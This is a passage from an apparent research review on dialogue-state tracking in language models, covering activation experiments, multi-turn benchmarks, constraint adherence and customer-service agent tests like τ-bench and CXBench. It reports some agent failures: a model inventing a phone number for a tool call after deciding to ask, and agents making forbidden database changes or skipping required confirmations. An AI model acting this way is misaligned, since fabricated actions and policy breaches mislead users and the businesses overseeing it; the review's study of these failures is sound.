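A second experiment changed the content of the mention. For each dialogue, the researchers made a copy in which the user named a different value, such as "south" instead of "north". At an early layer, they replaced the activations at "north" with those at "south", leaving the prompt text unchanged. This raised the share of cases in which the models wrote the substitute value from 9–12% to 58–67%.

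Pasting in random numbers, an unrelated value, or the right activations in the wrong place weakened the preference for the original value but did not reverse it. The swap also changed readouts of the dialogue's other values in 6% to 9% of cases. Still, the models mostly wrote the value held in the activations at the mention, so the mention works as their record of the value.

### After a change of mind

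A record of this kind has no obvious way to delete an entry. In 304 SGD test cases where the user changed a value, a readout choosing between the old and new values identified the old one at its mention 87% to 90% of the time and the new one at its mention 89% to 94% of the time. The network's design guarantees most of this, since later words cannot alter earlier activations. The readout does not test whether the old mention still affects the output.

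To answer this question, Dokme and Heck wrote 214 pairs of short dialogues. In a typical pair, the user asks for a cheap hotel, names an area, and then says to make it expensive instead. In the last turn, the user confirms the change in the first version, but says to ignore it and keep the original price range in the second. The word "cheap" is at the same position in both versions, but it is the user's final choice only in the second.

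The measure is the model's preference for "cheap" over "expensive",

$$z = \log P(\text{cheap}) - \log P(\text{expensive}),$$

and the amount by which $z$ changes when the researchers hide "cheap". Averaged over the eight models, hiding it lowered $z$ by 14.66 when "cheap" was current and by 6.31 when it was superseded. The effect was weaker after supersession in every model, and hiding random words of the same length did almost nothing. Assuming natural logarithms, a drop of 6.31 cuts the odds of "cheap" against "expensive" by a factor of about 550.

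That number may overstate the influence of a value the user has withdrawn because, as the researchers point out, hiding the only mention of a word makes the word less likely whatever its status. The gap between 14.66 and 6.31 is better evidence, since it shows that the last turn changed how much the same word counted. Hiding the mention also reduced the models' share of correct choices more when the value was current than when it had been withdrawn. The difference was 5 percentage points in the smaller OLMo model and 86 in the smaller Qwen model.

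There is more direct evidence that old mentions can cause mistakes. When the researchers hid the old mention in queries where two of the smaller models had used an outdated value, the models got a good share of those queries right.

They also followed the SGD changes over time, comparing how strongly each model depended on the old and new mentions. At the turn of the change, every model depended more on the new mention, by 8 to 19 units on the same logarithmic scale. One turn later, the difference was at most 3 units, and in three models it was slightly negative. By the fourth turn, four models showed no detectable difference and the other four depended more on the old mention.

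This does not mean that the models went back to the old value. The experiment hid only the original mentions, so if the system had replied "a hotel in the north, then", the model could take "north" from that reply. Such repetition probably explains much of the drop. The sample also shrank, from 727 cases at the turn of the change to 334 four turns later, because many conversations ended sooner. Even so, the old mention still had a sizeable effect on the model's preferences after four turns.

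### Accumulate, select, act

Dokme and Heck sum up their results as "append, select, deploy". Information accumulates in the conversation, and new values do not erase old ones. When the model acts, it has to select the value that currently applies and then use it in the action.

In the hotel conversation, "east" and "north" are both available after turn 3. A model that searches for a cheap four-star hotel in the east has selected the wrong area. One that searches the whole town may have had the right area available but left it out of the query. The researchers sort the models' natural errors by this distinction and build a small controller that uses the slot readout to correct queries.

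On this account, these models always retain "east" after turn 3, and an error occurs only when they use it instead of the new value. A classical tracker would still have "east" in its record only if the update had failed. So a developer who finds that the model can still repeat the old value has learned very little about whether the model will act on that value.

The evidence for the three steps is uneven. The design of the network nearly guarantees accumulation, and the hiding and swapping experiments show that the accumulated mentions matter. The evidence for selection is weaker, because the researchers could not find where in the network it happens.

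Researchers trained a readout at the decision site to tell which of two competing values was current. On 960 test items, half from each version of a paired dialogue, it was right 51% to 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the SGD changes it was right 48% to 58% of the time. Nonlinear readouts did no better on the four models where the researchers tried them.

Taken alone, this could suggest that the models do not work out which value is current. But the researchers also let the models answer the same items, and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the current value in both versions:

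| Model | Both versions right | Single items right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 2.7% | 43.4% |
| OLMo, 7B | 9.0% | 46.7% |
| Llama, 8B | 21.0% | 46.3% |
| Mistral, 7B | 25.8% | 58.0% |
| OLMo, 32B | 41.0% | 68.9% |
| Mistral, 24B | 58.8% | 78.4% |
| Qwen, 72B | 59.8% | 75.6% |
| Llama, 70B | 72.1% | 84.2% |

Random guessing would get both versions right in 25% of pairs, so the four smallest models did no better than chance. The small Qwen model got exactly one version right in about 81% of pairs, as it would if it ignored the user's last instruction and gave the same answer both times. The larger models did far better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama still chose correctly on 82% of the items that the readout got wrong.

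So the larger models can tell which value is current, even though the readout missed this ability. They may work it out only while writing the value, or spread the information over several positions. The failed readout is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability. The behavioural scores are better evidence, and they point to a weakness in small models that shrinks as models get larger. Even the best of the eight models failed more than a quarter of the pairs.

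These models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and they wrote their queries without first reasoning in text. Such reasoning had helped the models of that period on the state puzzles.

### Boxes, drinks and swaps

Research on how language models track objects in stories had already found something similar, mostly in tasks that involved no booking. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. "Beliefs" here means what a character thinks is in a container. The models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, solved the task with what the researchers call a lookback. As a model reads, it stores a kind of address next to each drink. When it reaches the question, it forms a matching pointer, and attention follows the pointer back to the drink.

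One experiment shows the model using the pointer. The correct answer was coffee in the original story and tea in a second story with different drinks. The researchers copied activations from the end of the second prompt into the first. When they copied them from late layers, the model answered "tea", so by then the activations contained the drink itself. When they copied them from middle layers, the model answered "beer". Beer was the drink in the original story at the position the second story's pointer referred to, so at that stage the activations held a location and not a drink.

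This closely fits the booking results, where exact values are hard to read at the decision site and become readable once the slot name specifies which value to fetch. Prakash and colleagues also suggest why training would produce such a method. A model processes text from left to right, before it sees the question, so it makes sense to leave information in place, with an address for retrieving it, instead of working out the answer to every possible question.

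*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) likewise finds the information used for retrieval at the last token, in layers 16 to 18. It also cautions that earlier work had tested position-based pointers only in narrow settings.

Neither experiment involved a state that changes, but *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied one. A rabbit is in box R and a sock is in box S, the two boxes swap contents, and the model is asked what is in box R. A model could update its record at the swap, or leave the record alone and apply the swap when asked. In four instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, the evidence favoured the second method. The model retrieved "sock" from the sentence that first mentioned it, and worked out only at the end that box R now held what had been in box S.

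In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of cases right, compared with 100% for the whole model. Leaving old information in place is therefore not a defect as long as the model applies the change correctly when needed.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested stories with seven boxes and a longer series of operations, mainly on the model CodeLlama-13B. A readout just before the answer could identify whether an object was in the box in question nearly 90% of the time (guessing gives about 50%). A readout for the location of every object stayed below 30% (guessing gives about 12%). The model had collected the information it needed about one box without representing the contents of all seven.

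The models track the removal of objects unreliably. They seem to mark a removed object as gone from every box, whichever box the story names. When a story put a hat in box 3 and then said to remove the hat from box 0, which held no hat, CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped it from box 3 in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When a story removed a peach and later put it back in a different box, CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 1%.

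Close parallels arise in booking, where a user may drop "east" for the hotel but still want a restaurant in the east, or may go back to asking for the east. Tang and colleagues did not test such dialogues, so it is an open question whether booking agents make the same mistake.

Some models do compute a state as they go. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes how models combine a series of reorderings inside the network. In one procedure, the model first works out whether the final arrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach, then works out the rest. Tang and colleagues suspect that the tasks explain the difference from the box stories. The reordering models were fine-tuned for the purpose, whereas the box stories already give the answer by name, so a model can get by with looking it up. Most booking values also appear by name, so looking them up is the likelier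 method there.

### Many updates, and stronger models

Looking up the current value should get harder as superseded values pile up. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform", and then asked for the latest value in each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates per category, which ranged from 3 to 400. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. Telling the models to forget earlier values or focus on recent ones barely helped.

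Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models and also asked for the first value in each category. Every model did worse on the latest value than on the first. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. On an endurance scale that runs to about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 for the latest value and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 22. Model size explained almost none of the variation between models, whereas size clearly helped among the eight booking models.

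These tests are far harsher than a hotel booking, in which a user might change one or two details, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent will search in the wrong part of town. They are better evidence of the type of error to expect, and a likely one is using an older value for the same slot.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts tracking problems by the kind of update. Replacing a variable's value, as "make it the north" does, is among the easier kinds. Four of the strongest recent models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on it, and open 7-billion-parameter models reached about 90% in the best of six text formats. Swaps and updates that depend on the current value are harder. On both, those four models fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000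 and 64,000 tokens.

Users sometimes make the harder kinds of request, such as "add one more night" or "swap the two hotels around". But a booking conversation contains only a few of these, while StateBench problems run to thousands of updates.

A model that can replace a value in a clean test may still fail to do so in conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) converted ordinary single-question tasks into conversations in which the user reveals, revises and sometimes redirects the request. Models from several families did substantially worse on these than on the original tasks. The researchers kept each task's original scoring, so the two settings are comparable, but a score for the final answer does not show whether a model missed a revision or registered it and failed to act on it.

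## Do models act on the state they can report?

A model that searches the east after the user has switched to the north may have missed the change or failed to act on it. An evaluator can tell which happened by copying the conversation just before the search. The evaluator asks the model what the user wants in one copy and lets the other continue as usual.

### Restating a constraint and obeying it

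*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) introduces StateTrack-Bench, a benchmark built around this idea. Each conversation contains one lasting constraint, which holds until the user changes it. "Recommend only Spanish restaurants for the rest of this search" would qualify, but "Find a Spanish restaurant" would not, because a single reply can satisfy it. The constraints cover numerical limits, output formats, personas, remembered facts and conditional rules, and few of them resemble booking details.

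Each test has three stages:

1. The user states the constraint.
2. The user makes further requests on the same topic without repeating the constraint. Some of them pull against it. After asking for exactly three bullet points, for instance, the user may ask for the pros and cons of several approaches.
3. At turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, the conversation splits into two branches. In one, the user makes another request and a judge checks the reply. In the other, the model has to list its active instructions.

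The second branch never feeds into the first, so the question cannot serve as a reminder. Let $r_i = 1$ if the model restates the constraint correctly in test $i$, and $b_i = 1$ if its reply passes. The share of the $N$ tests in which the model can state the constraint but fails to act on it is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i = 1 \text{ and } b_i = 0]$$

Seven models took 125 tests each:

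| Model | Replies that passed | At turn 3 | At turn 12 | Failures | Constraint restated after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
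| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

After 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could restate the constraint correctly. Zhu and Yuan conclude that most failures happen because models don't apply the constraint, not because they forget it.

One reason to be careful with that conclusion is that the length of the conversation made almost no difference. The average score was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, and without Gemini it rose slightly, from 95.3% to 96.0%. This may not hold for longer conversations. In a pilot with 40 conversations, GPT-5.4 fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash still scored 95%.

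Gemini also accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. The other models could restate the constraint after 27 of their 32 failures (84.4%), a similar share but from few cases. Each depth has 25 tests, so a single reply changes a model's score at that depth by four points. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4% overall, but its scores on the five kinds of constraint average 89%. Gemini's 54% at turn 12 would require 13.5 passes out of 25.

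A more serious problem is that a reply passes only if it both obeys the constraint and satisfies the user's latest request. If a model keeps to three bullet points but answers the question badly, it fails. When it can also restate the constraint, it looks as if it remembered the constraint but didn't follow it.

Zhu and Yuan ran a smaller check that scored the two requirements separately on 70 replies. Thirty replies failed, but 17 of them obeyed the constraint and only mishandled the request. The other 13 broke the constraint, and the model could restate it in only 3 of those cases. In 10 other replies, the model obeyed a constraint that it did not restate when asked. At least one of those failed restatements was a refusal to answer, so a failed restatement doesn't always mean the model has forgotten the constraint. Gemini restated the constraint in none of its 10 cases, which is hard to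 reconcile with 43 out of 47 in the main test.

The judge is a smaller worry. GPT-5.4 scored all the replies, including its own, although Zhu and Yuan write that the judge is never the model under evaluation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rescore 200 of the replies, and the two disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 6% and 8.5% of them. GPT-5.4 was 1.2 points more lenient towards its own replies, which could easily be chance, so favouritism probably did not affect the ranking much. But both disagreement rates are higher than the failure rates of five of the seven models, which were all below 6%.

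The best evidence for a real gap comes from a follow-up test without Gemini. A program checked whether replies obeyed the constraint, and the researchers asked for a restatement every time instead of only after failures. At turn 50, the six models obeyed the constraint in 65 of 72 cases and restated it correctly in the other seven. Five of those seven failures involved a model counting something in its own reply. A model that remembers a word limit but miscounts its words has trouble with counting, which is a different kind of mistake from searching for a hotel in the wrong part of town.

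The models also coped well when the user withdrew or changed a constraint. They followed the old version in only 1 of 35 replies.

### A correct thought and a wrong tool call

StateTrack-Bench compares two separate answers. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap within a single response, between the reasoning a model writes and the tool call that follows.

The researchers built pairs of situations that differ in one respect. In one, the user has given every value that a tool requires, so the tested model should call the tool. In the other, a language model has rewritten the user's message to leave out one value, so the tested model should ask for it. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons in text before it acts, on 300 pairs, with four responses to each situation.

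When the value was available, the model chose the right tool about 98% of the time. When it was missing, 95% of responses noted this in their reasoning, but only 65% asked the user for it.

In one example, a user asks to set up two-factor authentication and gives a user ID but not the phone number the tool needs. At the end of its reasoning, the model decides "to ask the user for their phone number". It then calls the tool with +1234567890, a number that appears nowhere in the conversation.

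In the classical pipeline, it would be hard to make a tool call by accident with a phone number the user never gave. The belief state would have an empty slot for the number, and a few lines of code could block the call until the user filled it. Without a separate record of what the user said, the call looks complete because every required field has a value.

In Lu and colleagues' breakdown of the gap, about 10% of the responses that noted the missing value planned to make the call anyway, with an invented value or an empty field. Of the responses that decided to ask or do something else first, 17.4% still called the tool. Both are failures of policy, since the model had the state right. The second is stranger because the model had also chosen a sensible next step.

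In 300 more pairs, the model could look up the missing value with another tool, and it did so first in about 75% of responses.

These figures depend on another language model's labels of the reasoning. The researchers compared the labels from that model, Qwen3.8-27B, with those of Claude Opus on a sample that deliberately included many rare cases. The two models agreed on whether the reasoning mentioned the missing value in 70% of that sample, and in an estimated 97% after weighting cases by how often they occur. So the 95% figure is probably about right.

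It is less clear how far the result extends, because the researchers ran this test only on one model with 8 billion parameters and on versions of it with further training. The training that Lu and colleagues propose cut the figure from 17.4% to 4.5%, so training can reduce the habit even in a small model. Written reasoning helped models keep track of the state puzzles, but it clearly does not guarantee that a model will use what it has written.

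### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users rarely give all the details of a booking at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle requests that arrive bit by bit. They split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, one original instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time.

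Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each form. The average score fell from 90% to 65%. The relative drop, calculated for each of the six tasks and then averaged, was 39%. On the task closest to booking, which requires the model to turn a request into tool calls, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8% to 36.3%.

Splitting up the instructions did little damage by itself. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original score.

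Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). When the request arrived in pieces, good runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did so in a given run depended largely on chance.

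A further experiment tested whether reminders help. In one version, the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message. In another, the user went through the conversation as before and then restated everything in a final message. These are the average scores on four tasks:

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
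| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the final message contained everything in the one-message version and GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower. Forgetting cannot explain the drop, because the final message included the whole request. The difference was the conversation before it, including the model's own earlier answers.

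Those answers seem to cause much of the harm. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Nobody controlled when the models answered, so harder problems might account for part of the difference. But on four tasks the answers also got longer with each attempt, and Laban and colleagues think that models build on their old answers instead of discarding the assumptions in them. This resembles the problem with superseded values, except that here the model made up the outdated value.

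The user in these experiments was a program with a script, and by the end of every conversation the model had been given enough information to finish the task. Laban and colleagues therefore suspect that real conversations go worse. But they might also go better, because live users can correct the model, as they probably did in Hudeček and Dušek's test.

### Is the model lost, or is the user unclear?

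Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. In their view, a model given half a request fills in what a typical user would want, because developers train models to be helpful and discourage evasive answers. When the user adds another fragment without objecting, the model takes this as agreement. They attribute the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume, and argue that larger models will not solve it.

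To test this, they added a second language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The answering model sees only the rewritten request. The rewriter follows a short list of rules, which another model drew up from five failed conversations per task, each paired with the complete instruction. Liu and colleagues used four of the six tasks and put the pieces in a logical order:

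| Model | Complete request | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Rewriting recovered between half and two thirds of the loss. The gain was largest on tool calls, where GPT-5.2's score rose from 35.6 to 76.2. Simpler aids did little for GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 54.7 with a conversation summary and 56.5 with a memory tool that stores facts about the user. Liu and colleagues infer that remembering what a user said is not the same as understanding what the user wants.

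The experiment supports that inference better than it supports their theory that no model could recover the intent from the conversation alone because users leave out information. In this benchmark the user has supplied every detail by the last turn, and the rewriter works from the same conversation plus a few general rules, so the models had the information but did not use it properly. One of the rules tells the rewriter to take details only from the user and to ignore the model's replies, which fits Laban and colleagues' finding that early guesses cause the failures.

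The rewritten request also partly serves as a belief state, because it restates what the user currently wants without the conversation history. All three models still scored 13 to 20 points lower than they did on complete requests.

The claim that better training cannot help also looks too strong. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains models to behave in a long conversation as they do when they get the whole request at once, and the method closes most of the gap between the two settings.

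### Newer models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the original test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%. Python programming improved most, with some models losing just 10% to 20%. GPT-5.2 lost nearly half its score in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but they left out two of the tasks.

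Other test results are more mixed. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) covers systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. Some found the evidence they needed but failed to use it across turns, just as models can report a state without acting on it. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance over multiple turns.

*ToolTurns* (2026) measures how well agents handle a series of requests with tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The cause of this drop is uncertain because the judge did not see tool results from earlier parts of the conversation and may have marked down answers that relied on them. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points but started from 57.6%, so a small drop does not show that a model handles long conversations well.

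None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Some systems avoid most of the loss, so it is not inevitable, but it was still common in models released well after the original experiment.

### How seldom models ask

Asking the user a question would have prevented the invented phone number and many of the early guesses. But on Laban and colleagues' tool-call and database tasks, models usually attempted an answer in the first turn, when the user had given only a general goal.

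Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how often this happens in ordinary use. "Grounding" in their title means conversational grounding. They analysed logs of people talking to ChatGPT and Bing Chat, along with the MultiWOZ conversations between human tourists and human clerks. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the purpose of each turn, and its labels matched human annotators' labels reasonably well.

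The language models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. A low rate is not necessarily a fault, since the human clerks in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns. The tourists they served had written instructions and mostly said clearly what they wanted, so the clerks had less to clear up.

The models and the clerks differed more on other measures. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a language model, against 3% with a human clerk. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions, which seek further information, as the language models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the clerks did. The models instead gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the clerks. Some of the contrast must come from the difference in tasks, since people bring all sorts of requests to ChatGPT.

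Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In the ChatGPT logs, a user's message initially had a 12% chance of correcting or rephrasing something. Immediately after one such message, the chance was 30%.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in the ChatGPT logs. The model should ask for clarification on some messages ("I need to remove a heart"), ask a follow-up question on others, and simply answer the rest. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when a plain answer was enough, but only 2% when they should have asked a question.

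The 2% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. To decide which messages called for a question, the researchers trained a small model to predict how users would react, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance. One of those messages asks what causes tailbone pain, and plenty of people would be happy with a direct answer. The tested models are also now old.

Even a small, older model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved to 54% when the researchers used a separate predictor to decide when to add an instruction to ask a question. The model could ask a suitable question once the predictor had signaled that one was needed.

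## Do models follow a dialogue policy written in the prompt?

Most tests of whether a model follows written rules put the whole rulebook in the prompt before the conversation starts. The model must then determine when each rule applies, without help from a separate predictor. This is the weaker form of explicit grounding, so a model that breaks a rule in these tests does so even though the rule is in its prompt.

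### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the test that much later work extends or criticises. It was developed at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It uses two fictional businesses, an online shop and an airline, each with a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy of procedures and restrictions. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.

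A language model, GPT-4 in the first version, plays the customer by following an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both figures. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the return saves her more, so the agent should return the bottle and not exchange the other items.

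A run goes like this:

1. The simulated customer opens the conversation.
2. The agent, which has the policy in its prompt, either answers the customer or calls a tool. The customer never sees the tool calls.
3. They carry on until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with a goal database that the researchers prepared. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the required information, which for Mei Davis means the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

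The score is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where the first factor is 1 if the two databases match and the second is 1 if the agent gave all the required information. Otherwise they are 0, so an agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one of the two figures fails the task.

This method is fair only if each task has exactly one correct ending. To achieve this, the researchers ran each shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, examined tasks with few or no successes, and rewrote ambiguous instructions. The advantage is that the grader doesn't have to judge the conversation, which can take any course.

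The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules depend entirely on the model. The airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership level and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. In another airline task, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking.

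In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, so it averaged just under half.

### Succeeding every time

A shop that handles the same request thousands of times needs an agent that gets it right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* separate attempts, averaged over tasks. If it succeeds on a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, that probability is $p^k$. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time passes all of eight attempts with probability

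$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

Programmers often use a less strict measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent and eight attempts, it is above 99.999%. Pass@k is the right measure when automatic tests can pick out a working program, but an agent serving a customer gets only one attempt.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and compute

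$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs and *k* = 2, for example, 15 of the 28 pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.54.

GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts, was under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. An average success rate is therefore a poor measure of reliability, because it does not show how the failures are spread across tasks.

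*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) shows the same thing more starkly. Guy tested models on 507 business workflows in areas such as retail, hospitality and car insurance. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 66.5% of the time and Kimi-K3, a leading open model, 57.4%. Opus would succeed in all of 20 attempts on 47.5% of the workflows and Kimi on 17.6%, so the gap between them grew from 9 points to 30.

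### From τ-bench to τ³-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a third business, a telecoms company, where the customer also has tools and the agent has to talk them through fixing a mobile phone. Scores fell significantly when the agent had to guide a customer instead of solving the problem alone, so part of the difficulty lies in the conversation rather than the reasoning. The scoring method for the shop and airline hardly changed. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the database must still end in the correct state and the customer must still get the right information.

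τ³-bench followed in March 2026, according to Barres. It corrected many of the old tasks and added spoken conversations and a banking domain, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, present in detail. The bank's rules are no longer in the prompt. They are scattered over about 700 documents, and the agent has to search for the ones it needs. Some of its tools appear only in those documents. To handle a disputed transaction, it might have to find the right dispute policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

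On the older domains, current models do far better than GPT-4o did. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, reran the English tasks in 2026 as part of building a Japanese version:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 tasks) | 35% | 61% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
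| Kimi-K3 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 88.9% |

Yano and colleagues calculated these scores after changing the program to count empty and malformed answers as failures. They ran Claude Fable 5 only on the Japanese version, where it scored 90.7%, 84.5% and 99.4%.

The 2024 row is not strictly comparable, because the tasks and the simulated customer have changed. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page kept at Princeton University, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Yano and colleagues still found about a tenth of the airline and shop tasks invalid, so some of the remaining failures come from the tasks rather than the models. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1%.

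The banking tasks are much harder. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of them. Sierra's release announcement, *τ³-Bench*, reports that this rose only to 40% when the researchers gave it exactly the documents each task required. By the time Sierra tested Claude Opus 4.7, the best score was still only around 37%. At the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). The benchmark has only 97 tasks (*Learning on the Job*, 2026), so those three are effectively tied. The best score had doubled in under nine months, but the leaders still failed about half the tasks.

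Reasoning in text before acting probably accounts for some of the progress on the older domains. In Sierra's comparison, text models that reasoned first completed about 85% of tasks, against about 54% for those that did not, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Voice agents completed 26% to 38% under realistic conditions, with background noise, accents and interruptions. They often misheard a name or an email address at the start, could not identify the customer, and never recovered.

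*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests whether a coding agent can build a customer-service agent, given a company's records and access to a client who knows the requirements. Simulated customers then test the agent it builds. The best set-up, Claude Opus 5 in the programming tool Claude Code, passed 23.9% of the conversations, while an agent designed by experts passed 82.2%. Working out the rules and building them into an agent seems to be much harder than serving customers with a well-built one.

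### The right outcome by the wrong route

An agent can produce the expected database without obeying the policy, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. For example, it might process Mei Davis's return without getting the explicit confirmation the policy requires and still receive a full score.

The comparison does catch breaches that change the database. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, logged every database change in 2,160 runs of the τ²-bench airline and shop tasks. Agents without extra safeguards made a forbidden change in 11.1% of runs. But many rules concern what the agent must say, ask or check, and an agent can break them and still leave the database correct.

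*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around those rules. Suppose a customer phones a bank to dispute a payment they did not make. If the bank wants written confirmation of the complaint, Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, requires it to say so during the call and give the address. Two agents can file identical disputes, and both will pass a check of the final database, even if one of them never tells the customer that the bank expects a letter.

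CXBench has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In each task, a simulated customer makes a request, and the agent works on it with tools for that industry. Yu and colleagues turned regulations into 53 "rule cards", each linking a legal source to the behaviour it requires and the evidence that would show that behaviour in the conversation record.

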